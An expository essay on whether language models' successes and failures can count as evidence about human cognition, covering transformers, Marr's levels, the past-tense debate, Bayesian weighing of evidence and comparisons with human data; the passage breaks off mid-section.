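# Can Language Models Serve as Evidence for or Against Theories of Human Cognition?

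## The question and the theories at stake

Cognitive science studies the mind as a system that takes in information, represents it and transforms it. For most of the field's history, only humans could hold a conversation, so a theory of how conversation works was a theory about humans. Now language models can hold conversations too. A language model is a neural network (a large web of simple numerical units) trained to predict text; ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models. Researchers disagree sharply about how these systems relate to the human mind. According to *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026), some cognitive scientists regard the networks behind them as the best current theories of natural language. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe critics who attribute the models' abilities to memorisation and shallow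 pattern matching.

Psychologists use short stories to test whether a child understands that people can be wrong (the best known is the Sally-Anne test). In one of these stories, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child has to say what the character believes is inside. A language model given this story correctly answers "chocolate". The question is what, if anything, this shows about how people arrive at the answer.

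A model's correct answer to this story shows little about human cognition without further premises. It does show that something other than a human brain can produce the right answer. The further conclusion that a learner can pick up belief tracking from text, with no inborn faculty for it, holds only if the model did not simply memorize the story and its answer during training. Concluding that people track beliefs by the same steps as the model would require far more, since very different procedures can produce the same word. It is also unclear how stable the success is. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe how the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, passed the original story but failed the altered one in many examples.

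### How a language model works

Text enters a model in pieces called tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then swaps each number for a vector, a list that may contain thousands of numbers. Training sets these vectors, and tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar ones.

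Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each token has its own vector, which passes up through the stack, and every layer adds to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. If a token's vector is *x* when it enters a layer, it leaves as *x + a + m*, where *a* comes from the layer's attention step and *m* from a second, "feed-forward" step. Because layers add to the vector rather than replacing it, a much later layer can still use what an early one contributed. An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer for one piece of text. Much of the evidence about how models work internally comes from reading activations, or from changing one in the middle of a run to see whether the output changes.

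Attention carries information from one token to another. For each token, the attention step computes weights over that token and the ones before it. The weights are positive and sum to one, and they determine how much each token contributes to *a*. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", a large weight on "class" lets information about the class flow into the vector for "it". Every layer has several such mechanisms, called attention heads, which run in parallel and can track different relations, such as which verb agrees with which subject. The feed-forward step then works on each token's vector separately. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, but over many layers it can lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

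After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. It learns to estimate P(token*ᵢ* | token₁, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁), the probability of the next token given all the earlier ones. After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability. During training, an optimisation procedure compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the network's weights to make that token slightly more probable. Training repeats this over trillions of words. To write, the model selects a probable token, appends it to the text and starts again. Developers usually train the model further on sample conversations and human ratings of its replies, so that it follows instructions.

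Nobody programs a language model with a rule of grammar or a procedure for tracking beliefs. Engineers train it to predict tokens, but it may learn to do other things that improve its predictions. For example, representing what the character in the popcorn story believes may help a great deal in predicting the story's last word reliably across many variations. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to treat the training objective as a full description of what a system does. Determining whether a given model represents beliefs requires evidence about that model beyond its training objective.

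### Marr's three levels

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. Adding up a grocery bill illustrates them. The computational level covers what the problem is and why anyone solves it. The shopper needs the sum of the prices because that is what she owes. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents the numbers and which steps it takes. A shopper with a pencil writes decimal digits in columns and carries from right to left, while an electronic till works on strings of ones and zeros. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out these steps, which are neurons and pencil marks for the shopper and transistors for the till.

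The shopper and the till agree at the computational level but differ at the other two. Claims about "how people think" are usually about the algorithmic level, which covers the representations people use and the order of the steps. A correct answer to the popcorn story bears directly only on the computational level, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour (multiple realizability).

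Keller and Eisenmann point out that engineers understand the chips language models run on, that the software consists of well-defined matrix multiplications, and that developers chose the training objective themselves. Developers still cannot predict from this what a trained model will be able to do. The matrix multiplications are the same whatever the model has learned. Researchers lack an account of what the billions of learned weights represent and which steps they carry out, just as psychologists lack the corresponding account of people.

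### What is in dispute

Language models matter to psychology because they bear on four disputes that predate them. One is about compositionality, in which complex meanings or thoughts are built from parts and depend on how those parts are combined. Anyone who can understand "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry", a pattern known as systematicity. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that only a system of structured symbols explains this pattern. Researchers disagree about whether neural networks, which represent information only as vectors, combine parts in the same sense, and whether a network that does so is a rival to the symbolic theory or a way of implementing it.

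Binding is the problem of representing what goes with what. Someone who sees a red square and a blue circle registers the same four features as someone who sees a blue square and a red circle, so a list of features cannot distinguish the two scenes. Theorists disagree about whether the mind needs something like variables with values in them to represent the pairings, or whether a pattern of activation can also do this.

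Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. The question is whether it depends on a specialised faculty or can develop through general learning, perhaps even learning from text. With language models, the first question is whether passing theory of mind tests shows the ability at all.

The dispute over innate knowledge is about what children could learn from the speech they hear. Many linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky hold that this speech fits many possible grammars, yet children arrive at the right one without explicit correction. They conclude that children must be born with constraints specific to language. Millière and Buckner note that large language models do not directly challenge this "poverty of the stimulus" argument, because the models train on text and code, and on orders of magnitude more words than any child hears.

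### The past-tense debate

Most of the arguments now made about language models appeared in the 1980s, in a debate over English verbs. The debate arose from connectionism, the programme of explaining cognition with networks of simple units and weighted connections, from which today's models descend.

Children learn the English past tense in three stages. At first they use a few past forms, such as "came" and "went", correctly. Then they start to say "comed" or "camed", and they will also supply "ricked" as the past of the invented verb "rick". Over several years they return to the correct irregular forms, while still giving new verbs the regular ending. The usual explanation was that children in the middle stage have discovered a rule and apply it too widely. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, set out to reproduce these stages in a network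 that contained no rule. They compared the idea to a honeycomb, whose regular shape can be described by a rule even though the forces that produce it contain no statement of that rule.

Their network had 460 input units for the sounds of the verb's stem, 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense, and a connection from every input to every output. They saw that using separate features for each sound would raise the binding problem, because the network could not represent which features belonged together in a word with more than one sound. They therefore made each unit stand for a feature of one sound together with a feature of each neighbouring sound. During training, the learning procedure compared the network's output with the correct form unit by unit. If an output unit was off and should have been on, the weights from all active inputs to that unit went up by one; if it was on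 and should have been off, they went down by one.

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained their network on ten frequent verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten passes. They then added 410 verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it on the whole set for another 190 passes. Performance on the early irregular verbs was good at first, fell when the new verbs were added, and slowly recovered. For roughly twenty passes, incorrect past-tense forms such as "gived" and "gaved" together outscored the correct ones. On 86 verbs that were not in the training set, the network got over 90 per cent of the sound features right, and it produced "wept" and "clung" without having been trained on them. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a rule may be only a description of the language, and that children do not have to work out what the rule is, or even that there is one.

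In *On Language and Connectionism*, Pinker and Prince (1988) called the model a tour de force but criticized it in detail. They defended a theory with two routes, a rule for regular verbs and memory for irregular ones. Their best argument about children concerned timing. The network's errors began exactly when the share of regular verbs in its training jumped from 20 to 80 per cent. Rumelhart and McClelland had admitted that this exaggerated the change, but defended it by pointing to the sudden growth of children's vocabularies. Pinker and Prince went to transcripts of children's speech and found that regular verbs made up about half of the children's verbs at every stage, with no jump before the errors began. The network had therefore reproduced the curve from a cause that is absent in children. Plurals also show that the errors don't depend on such a jump. English nouns are overwhelmingly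 regular from the start, yet a boy called Adam said "feet" nine times in the recordings before he first said "foots".

They found a similar mismatch behind the error "ated". The network produces such forms by blending "ate" and "eated". But when the psychologist Stan Kuczaj gave children the correct stem first, in a phrase with "will", they almost stopped making errors of this kind, which suggests that children mistake "ate" for a stem and add the ending to it. The network and the children produce the same output through different steps, which is a difference at Marr's algorithmic level, and researchers needed a test designed to separate the two explanations to detect it.

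The network also got 24 of 72 new regular verbs wrong, by Pinker and Prince's count. For six of them, including "jump", it gave no answer strong enough to count, and one of its answers for "mail" was "membled". The error rate depends on the scoring. Rumelhart and McClelland reported that the correct form was among the network's answers for 60 of the 66 regular verbs on which it gave any, while *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs*, which presents a rival symbolic model, counts 37 of all 86 test verbs as wrong or ambiguous. Rumelhart and McClelland also pointed out that young children in a classic experiment gave the regular form for only 51 per cent of invented verbs. That is a fair point about children, but a theory of learning also has to explain how they become adults, who do not say "membled".

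A different objection was that the network could learn too much. It could learn to reverse every word, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it could learn to copy words, though no human language forms words by reversal. If a network learns patterns absent from human languages as easily as patterns found in them, its success on the patterns found in them does little to explain why languages are as they are.

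Pinker and Prince concluded from this that a model that duplicates a phenomenon does not thereby refute the traditional explanation of it. They also distinguished two readings of a network. On the "eliminative" reading, the network replaces rules, which survive only as rough summaries of behaviour. On the "implementational" reading, it shows how neural hardware carries out the rules, and the theory of rules stays in place. In a subsequent exchange, Prince and Pinker (1988) complained that connectionists inconsistently claimed both that their networks made interesting predictions and that they could compute anything. Answering a list of questions from Stevan Harnad, Pinker and Prince added that they had never denied that a network could learn the past tense in principle, and that they were asking which theory of people is true.

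That distinction still matters, because later work overcame most of the plain failures. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, trained a more modern network on the same task and found that most of the 1988 criticisms no longer applied. It was almost perfect on regular verbs it had not seen. But according to *How do we get there?* (2022), a closer analysis in 2019 found that its answers for invented verbs only weakly matched people's, so being much better at English had not made it a good model of English speakers. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2014), in *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents*, found it unclear who had won the debate, though they thought the study of language had absorbed the original network's core ideas, especially the attention to statistical patterns.

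Disputes about language models tend to follow the same pattern. Someone claims that an ability requires a certain ingredient, and then a network that lacks it, or at least was not built with it, turns out to have the ability. Critics look for mistakes that no person would make, such as the past-tense model's "membled" for "mailed", or a language model's failure on a false-belief task when the bag is transparent. They object that no child learns from trillions of words, as Pinker and Prince objected to the sudden increase in regular verbs in the past-tense model's training, or they ask whether the network would learn an impossible language just as readily. If the ability survives these challenges, they may reply that the network has acquired the ingredient and merely implements the older theory. Researchers can now test that reply by intervening on the activations of networks that do far more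 than inflect verbs.

### Two directions of inference

Rumelhart and McClelland used a model to draw conclusions about people, and arguments of this kind depend heavily on what the model lacks. If a network without built-in rules masters a task, it is an existence proof that the task can be done without such rules, even if the network resembles people in no other way. The further claim that people also manage without these rules requires evidence that the network makes similar errors to people, learns under similar conditions, and ideally goes through similar internal steps.

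The opposite inference runs from people to the model. Children who pass the popcorn test understand mistaken beliefs; the model passes; so the model understands them too. The weak point is the test, which psychologists have checked on humans, but Keller and Eisenmann see reason to doubt that it measures the same thing in a machine. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case, a machine that converses perfectly by looking up every reply in an enormous stored list. Millière and Buckner (2024) report in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that most philosophers deny that such a machine would be intelligent, because of how it arrives at its answers. Language models differ from Block's machine in that they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. But his example shows that good answers alone cannot justify ascribing human-like reasoning to a machine.

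Combining the two inferences can easily make an argument circular. A researcher might credit a model with human-like belief tracking because it passes a human test, then cite the model as evidence of how humans track beliefs. The researcher would then be assuming the resemblance that needed proof. One inference can also hold when the other fails. A model may reason well by its own methods and still be useless as a theory of people, much as a cash register totals a bill correctly by steps that no shopper uses.

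## What a model's success or failure can prove about people

Researchers draw four kinds of conclusion about people from language models. When a model succeeds at a task, some conclude that the task does not require an ingredient long thought necessary, and others conclude that people don't use that ingredient either. When researchers find out how a model does the task, they may conclude that people do it the same way. When a model fails, they may conclude that people have something the model lacks. Only the conclusion about necessity follows deductively. The other three depend on further premises about people, and much of the dispute is over whether those premises are justified.

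### Showing that an ingredient is not necessary

Suppose a linguist claims that no learner can acquire a grammar without inborn constraints specific to language. If a model without such constraints has acquired a grammar, the claim is false. Because the claim is about every learner, one counterexample is enough, even if the model runs on silicon or learns in a way no child could.

*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) compares this use of language models with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of counter on a grid and moved any counter if less than some share of its neighbours, say a third, were of its own kind. This rule represented a mild preference, yet the counters ended up in separate neighbourhoods. Schelling did not try to show that his grid resembled a real city, so it could not show why any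 real city is segregated. But many people had believed that only strong prejudice or systematic discrimination could produce segregation, and the grid gave them a reason to doubt it. Suzuki and Sugawara call this a how-possibly explanation, which describes one way a phenomenon could come about, as opposed to a how-actually explanation, which identifies what does bring it about.

In practice each premise of the argument is hard to establish. The model may not have the ability, even if it passes a test for it. Kodner, Payne and Heinz, in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, give an example from BLiMP, a widely used collection of sentence pairs. A model passes if it rates the grammatical sentence in a pair as more probable than the ungrammatical one. The designers meant some of the pairs to test whether a model can make a verb agree with a distant subject, which would require it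 to represent the structure of the sentence. Kodner and colleagues found that in two-thirds of these pairs the verb phrase comes straight after the subject, as in "Most legislatures haven't disliked children." In the rest, the subject is always the leftmost noun. A model could therefore get a perfect score by making every verb agree with the leftmost noun, without representing any structure.

The model may also have the ingredient after all, because its design makes some generalisations easier to learn than others. Kodner and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks learned from a small data set that fitted both a rule based on hierarchical structure and one based on linear order equally well. Some network designs settled on the hierarchical rule and others on the linear one, so the designs must have had their own biases. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) likewise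 notes that researchers contest the claim that networks are free of bias. The theory being tested also determines whether the model must lack the ingredient before or after training. If the claim is that X must be innate, a model that starts without X and learns it is a counterexample. The same model doesn't refute the claim that the ability requires structured symbols, because training may have produced the symbols, and only evidence about the trained model's internals can settle whether it did.

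Finally, the claim may be narrower than it sounds. The poverty of the stimulus argument is about children, who hear at most about ten million words a year by Kodner and colleagues' estimate, so only models trained on far less text than usual bear on it directly. Linguists can legitimately retreat to this narrower claim, but they can then no longer say that no machine could learn a grammar from examples alone.

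### Concluding that people do without it too

If a language model can do a task without a certain mechanism, it doesn't follow that people do the task without it too. Sharks can find prey by sensing electric fields, which proves that an animal can hunt without echolocation, but dolphins still hunt with it. The linguist Philip Resnik uses this comparison to warn against expecting models and people to work alike, as Futrell and Mahowald report in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), their reply to 25 commentaries on an article about language models and linguistics.

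The psychologist Steven Piantadosi claims that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language, because they learn syntax by prediction alone, with no explicit rules and no innate universal grammar. Suzuki and Sugawara object that this mistakes a how-possibly explanation for a how-actually one. The models may have shown that grammar can be learned without innate rules, but children could still learn it another way.

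The argument that people lack X needs an extra premise, and there are two candidates. One is that people acquire the ability in much the same way as the model, which requires evidence about people. The other is that the only serious reason for crediting people with X was the belief that nothing could have the ability without X. A model that succeeds without X removes that reason. This does not prove that people lack X, but it can make that conclusion much more probable, and most of these arguments are better judged in terms of probability than proof.

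### How far a success should move belief

Bayes's rule specifies how much a piece of evidence E should change the probability of a theory T. It depends on how probable E would be if T were true, and how probable if T were false:

P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / [P(T) × P(E | T) + P(not T) × P(E | not T)]

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a psychologist gives a probability of 0.6 to theory T, which holds that people track one another's beliefs with a specialised inborn faculty. A language model then passes a set of false-belief tests. She thinks a model trained on so many stories about people would probably pass whether or not T is true, and puts the probability of a pass at 0.8 if T is true and 0.9 if it is false. The probability that T is true and the model passes is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the probability that T is false and the model passes is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Her new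 probability for T is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.36), or about 0.57, so the model's success gives her hardly any reason to change her mind about people.

Now let T be a bolder theory, that no system can track beliefs unless it has such a faculty built in, and that people therefore have one. She starts at 0.6 again. If T is true, a pass should be nearly impossible. She gives it a probability of 0.02 rather than zero because the model might have passed by some trick, or its engineers might have built in something like the faculty without noticing. If T is false, she gives a pass a probability of 0.5. The products are 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so her probability for T drops to 0.012 / 0.212, or about 0.06.

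The theory's probability falls so sharply because the theory gives the result a probability of only 0.02. A figure that low is justified only if the theory rules out the result, and a theory about how people do something does not rule out other systems doing it differently. Many theories of human cognition, such as the theory that English speakers represent sentences as nested phrases, have no implications for artificial systems. People estimating whether a transformer trained on internet text will pass a grammar test would rely on what is known about transformers, so those who accept the theory and those who reject it should arrive at the same figure. If both groups estimate 0.7, the figure cancels out, and a 0.6 probability that the theory is true stays at 0.6. The theory's supporters can fairly say that the model's success doesn't count against it, but by the same reasoning they can't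 count the next model's failure in its favour.

People may still have the faculty even if a model refutes the bold theory that no system can do without it. How far the psychologist should lower her belief that people have it depends on why she held that belief. Suppose she gave the bold theory a probability of 0.5, and thought that if it was false there was still a 0.2 chance that people happen to have the faculty. Her total was 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and it should fall to 0.2 once a model refutes the theory. A colleague who also gave the theory 0.5 but has independent evidence of the faculty, perhaps from experiments with infants, might put the second figure at 0.9. His belief should fall only from 0.95 to 0.9.

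The arithmetic is simple, and linguists disagree mainly about which figures to use. Futrell and Mahowald argue that if the success of language models should shift belief in either direction, it should shift it towards connectionism, because a connectionist of the 1980s could say "I knew it could work" and a generative linguist could not. They accept that the models may have succeeded by learning the structures that generative linguists describe. They would count that as a striking victory for those linguists, but showing it would require evidence from inside the models. Müller (2025), in *Large Language Models*, argues that the models differ too much from human brains to refute Chomsky's theories, but that their success makes the claims about innateness less plausible.

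### Inferring how people do it from how the model does it

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that researchers often rely on an elementary fallacy when they infer how people do a task from how a model does it. This inference is especially tempting when the model's answers or activations closely match human data. Guest and Martin put statements from published work in computational neuroscience into logical form. A typical argument runs: if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, it does what people do; this model correlates; therefore it does what people do.

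The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin think that nobody, on reflection, believes its first premise, that a model does what people do if it correlates with human data. Plenty of things correlate with brain data without working like a brain. The premise that researchers can defend is the converse, that a model will correlate with human data if it does what people do. Inferring from this premise and a correlation that the model does what people do is affirming the consequent. It is the same mistake as concluding from a wet street that it must have rained, when a street-cleaning lorry may have just gone by.

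A model can match human behavior without working the way people do, because different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. This is called multiple realizability. Guest and Martin illustrate it with two clocks that have identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a chip. Both tell the time, but opening the digital clock reveals nothing about the gears in the other one. The same problem affects finer measurements than right and wrong answers. Psycholinguists often compare human reading times with surprisal, a measure of how improbable a model rates each word, but *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) warns that many types of model yield similar surprisal values. A good fit to reading times is therefore weak evidence that people read the way any one of those models does.

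One reply is that scientists rarely mean such arguments as proofs. A wet street makes it more likely that it rained, and most scientific evidence supports a hypothesis in the same way, by confirming its predictions. Guest and Martin anticipate this reply. They grant that adding "may" makes the argument probabilistic, and that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as the fallacy. But they hold that probabilistic arguments also need premises that fit the world, and that inference to the best explanation requires good explanations to choose from. They suspect that computational neuroscience may not have any yet.

 

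The reply answers the charge of fallacy, but the underlying objection stands. Suppose the probability that a model and people use the same steps is 0.1 before any comparison. Suppose also that their answers will match with probability 0.95 if they use the same steps and 0.6 if they don't. A match then raises the probability that they use the same steps from 0.1 to only about 0.15. If the probability of a match between different mechanisms were 0.05 instead of 0.6, the same result would raise it to about 0.68. Multiple realizability matters because it keeps the probability of a match between different mechanisms high, so researchers who want to learn about people from a model have to find measurements on which different mechanisms would be unlikely to match.

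Some philosophers go much further and conclude from multiple realizability that psychologists can ignore brains and neural networks altogether. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, use chess to argue against this conclusion. People can play chess with wooden pieces, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand, so a pawn is not any particular kind of object. Someone who already knows the rules learns nothing about strategy from the shape of the pieces. But someone working out the rules by watching can learn from the fact that all the pieces in the front row look alike, since this suggests that they move alike. Psychologists are like this observer because they don't know the rules of the mind in advance.

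McGrath and Russin are right that details of one system can suggest what to look for. But the chess analogy is less reassuring for language models, because the observer at the chessboard is watching the game she wants to understand, while researchers studying a language model still need to find out whether it works the way people do. A mechanism found in a model is only a hypothesis about people until evidence from people supports it, though it is often one that nobody would have thought of otherwise. Even the claim about the model may be open to doubt, since several mechanistic explanations can fit the same network.

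### Convergence under shared constraints

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Dan Yamins have proposed the contravariance principle: the harder a task, the fewer ways there are to do it, so two systems that both manage a hard task are likely to work similarly. For example, there are many ways to tell black from white, but perhaps only a few to recognise thousands of objects from any angle. If the principle holds for language, different mechanisms are less likely to produce the same behaviour than the clock example suggests, and a model's success is better evidence about people.

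In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved a version of the principle for neural networks. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a fixed linear formula converts one network's activations into the other's, even if no unit in one behaves like any unit in the other, and strongly aligned if the units match one to one, apart from differences of scale. They measure a task's difficulty by *m*, the smallest number of units a layer must use to solve it. They prove that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, and the units meet certain conditions, then at least a fraction *m/d* of the first network's units at the earlier layer have an exact partner in the other network, where *d* is the number of units in that layer. For example, if the layer has 100 units and the task needs 80 of them, at least 80 must have a partner.

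The proof relies on the non-linear step that each unit applies between layers, such as replacing every negative number with zero. This step puts a kink in the unit's response at a particular place. A linear formula cannot remove or create a kink, so if the two networks still agree after the step, their kinks must have been in the same places before it. Further theorems assume weak alignment only at the last layer and show that, for minimal solutions to a hard enough task, this alignment extends back through all the earlier layers. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that artificial networks and brains will probably inevitably converge when the tasks are hard enough.

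The theorems apply to networks that solve the same task, have similar layered designs and have few or no spare units. Brains and language models may not meet these conditions. A large language model may have a lot of spare capacity, and it learns to predict text, whereas a child learns to talk to people about a world she can see and touch. Resnik also doubts that the principle carries over from vision to language, because language breaks down into very distinct subproblems. Futrell and Mahowald answer that psycholinguists have exaggerated these divisions, and cite evidence that people process sounds, syntax and meaning together. They concede that convergence could be possible and still not happen, so researchers have to check.

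Cao and Yamins have also proposed that a model explains how a system actually works only if it takes the same kind of input, performs the relevant task and predicts a broad range of the system's behaviour. Its internal states must also map onto the system's by the same kind of transformation that maps one individual's brain onto another's. Suzuki and Sugawara consider an object-recognition network a good example of a model that meets these conditions, because it makes errors similar to those of humans and other primates, and its early, middle and late layers predict activity in successive visual areas. They think language models do not meet the conditions yet, partly because neuroscientists know much less about the stages by which the brain processes language. How well language models match human reading and brain recordings also depends on linking hypotheses, which relate a quantity in the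 model to one in people.

### Prediction, explanation and idealised models

Kodner and colleagues raise a different objection, that a language model would not be a theory of language even if it predicted human behaviour perfectly, because a theory has to explain. Their example is Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the planets move on circles upon circles around the Earth. By adjusting the circles, astronomers could fit the observations very well, and at first better than Copernicus could with the Sun at the centre, even though Copernicus was closer to the truth. Kodner and colleagues also point to neural networks that predict how three bodies will move under one another's gravity, a problem for which physicists have no general formula. Researchers can use such a network as a tool, but nobody proposes to replace the theory of gravity with it. Kodner and colleagues think language models are tools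 in the same sense.

*A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism* (Guest and Martin, 2025) traces the confusion to a change in what researchers want from networks. Before about 2010, connectionists typically built a network to find out what followed from their ideas. Guest and Martin quote James McClelland, one of the designers of the past-tense model, who described models as "tools for exploring the implications of ideas" and denied that a good fit makes a model the true explanation. Since then, some researchers have come close to equating understanding with prediction. Guest and Martin quote one who holds that understanding a phenomenon means, first of all, predicting all the explainable variation in the data.

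Philosophers of science have a less demanding notion of a model. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt point out that scientists routinely use models that are idealised, incomplete and wrong in places. Newton's model of Mercury's orbit is a good one, even though it treats the planet and the Sun as points, doesn't explain how gravity travels between them, and gets the orbit slightly wrong. Thermometers gave precise and reliable readings decades before anyone had a successful theory of temperature. Even Ptolemy's system must have captured real regularities, because it could predict where the planets would be. Ladyman and Nefdt argue that language models capture facts about how language could and could not be, as well as how people have used it, and place them somewhere between Ptolemy's and Kepler's models of the solar system.

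This defence covers only the use of language models to study language, because Ladyman and Nefdt think that the models probably arrive at their output by different means from people. Grindrod (2024) makes the distinction explicit. He treats language models as models of public languages, the shared social systems that people speak, rather than of the processes in a speaker's head. A model could be excellent for that purpose and still be no evidence about how anyone thinks. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, is more hopeful about using models to study the mind. He argues that researchers who control what a model learns from, and intervene on its internals, can use it to narrow down hypotheses about human linguistic competence. On this view, researchers can use a model much as they use a laboratory animal, to run experiments they could not run on a child, but they have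 to justify every inference from the model to the child.

Kodner and colleagues' objection therefore holds against anyone who offers a trained network as a theory in itself. It is weaker against someone who uses the network to test a theory stated in words or equations, a use Kodner and colleagues consider legitimate.

### What failures show

Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman argue that a model's successes are more informative than its failures, because a success proves that some network can do the task, while a failure may only reflect immature technology. Kodner and colleagues argue the opposite, because many mechanisms can lead to success. In their view, a success is weak evidence that the model resembles people, but a failure proves that that model, as trained, is not an adequate model of them.

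Warstadt and Bowman are right about what is possible for a network. Kodner and colleagues are answering a different question, whether the network resembles people, and they are right about that too. Failure is stronger evidence than success when a model can easily succeed by other means. In the earlier example, a match in behaviour raised the probability that the model and people use the same steps from 0.1 to about 0.15. With the same figures, a mismatch has a probability of 0.05 if the steps are the same and 0.4 if they are different, so it lowers the probability that they are the same from 0.1 to about 0.01.

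The arithmetic also supports Guest and Martin's complaint that some researchers count a network's successes as evidence that it sees the way people do, without counting its failures as evidence against this. For example, an engineer can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people see no difference, and an image-recognition network will then classify it as a gibbon. These researchers tend to respond that the network needs different training or an added mechanism. They may be right, but the error is still evidence that the network doesn't see the way people do.

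Kodner and colleagues acknowledge that one network's failure does not show that others will fail, so they rely on failures that persist. Children give irregular verbs a regular past tense, as in "comed", in roughly 5 to 10 per cent of cases. They rarely make the opposite mistake of giving a regular verb an irregular past tense, such as "wang" for "wing", with a rate of about 0.2 per cent in English. According to Kodner and colleagues, networks of many designs have failed to reproduce this asymmetry over the decades since the past-tense debate began. This repeated failure is better evidence of a general weakness than any single error, though a future design could still overcome it.

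A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what she does on a given occasion with limited memory and attention. English grammar allows clauses inside clauses without limit, but people lose track after two or three. Linguists do not conclude that these people lack the rule. The same distinction may apply to models. Futrell and Mahowald discuss a test in which critics told models to treat "glart" as both a noun for alien creatures and a verb for pleasing, then asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, who are professional linguists, were not sure how to answer. A wrong answer might reflect unclear instructions, or trouble talking about grammar rather than using it. When they tried the question on Claude Opus 4.6, a more recent model, it gave the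 intended answer and noted that the answer depends on how the verb assigns its roles.

Critics also use the distinction against the models. Ladyman and Nefdt discuss the philosopher Gabe Dupre, who argues that linguists study competence, while language models learn only to predict performance. Some patterns in performance, such as the missing subject in "Met Poppy at the office", do not reflect the rules of grammar. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* cites a related criticism by Danny Fox and Roni Katzir, that the models fail to separate what is correct from what is likely, even though a very improbable sentence can be perfectly grammatical. Ladyman and Nefdt reply that performance must carry some information about competence, since otherwise linguists could learn nothing about grammar from recorded speech or text. That seems right, but it leaves open how much of the competence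 a given model has recovered.

Attributing an error to performance limits is only useful if someone can test that explanation. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning* (Millière, 2024) argues that patterns of performance constrain claims about competence only when researchers have well-supported assumptions about the test. A person who cannot multiply two four-digit numbers in her head may do it easily with pencil and paper, which shows that memory was the obstacle. Researchers can do something similar with a model by simplifying the instructions, or by comparing the probabilities it gives to two sentences instead of prompting it to judge them. If the errors disappear, the model had the competence, but if they persist through every such change, it becomes hard to blame them on performance limits.

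Even when a model really lacks a competence, its failure does not show why. A model that fails where people succeed may lack inborn grammar, structured symbols, experience of the physical world or simply enough of the right training data, and supporters of each explanation can cite the failure as evidence. To decide between them, an experimenter has to add one of these ingredients, keep everything else the same and see whether the model then succeeds. Success would show that the ingredient is enough to fix that model's failure, but it would take evidence from people to show whether they rely on it too.

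## Comparing models with human behaviour and brain recordings

Researchers can learn about people by comparing them with a model only if they use measurements on which different mechanisms would give different results. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) divides such a comparison into four stages. The researcher adapts a human task for a model, states which of the model's numbers corresponds to which human measurement, measures the fit, and repeats the comparison with rival models.

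### The four stages

Their example is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which a person sees a grid of shapes with the last one missing and picks the shape that completes the pattern. The psychologist Taylor Webb and colleagues turned the shapes into digits so that a language model could take the test. In a simple made-up version, the rows are "3 1, 3 2, 3 3", "6 1, 6 2, 6 3" and "8 1, 8 2, ?". The first digit might stand for the kind of shape and the second for its size. The kind stays the same along each row and the size goes up by one, so the answer is "8 3".

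This adaptation keeps the relations between the cells but removes part of the task. Someone looking at the pictures has to notice that size matters and that, say, line thickness does not. The digits leave out everything irrelevant, so a result on the digit version may not carry over to the original test.

Most of the difficulty lies in the second stage, stating how the model's numbers relate to the human data. In the third stage, the researcher compares the model's accuracy, errors and (if the link provides them) response times with people's. Shah and colleagues warn against relying on the overall fit, because psychologists design experiments around a few conditions in which theories disagree. Suppose one theory is that people work out the rule for each row, and another is that they pick whatever looks most like the neighbouring cells. On many puzzles both theories predict the right answer.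 But if the experimenter offers "8 2" as an option in the puzzle above, people should often choose it if they go by resemblance, but not if they work out the rule. A model could match people's average score over a hundred puzzles and still choose this option when people don't.

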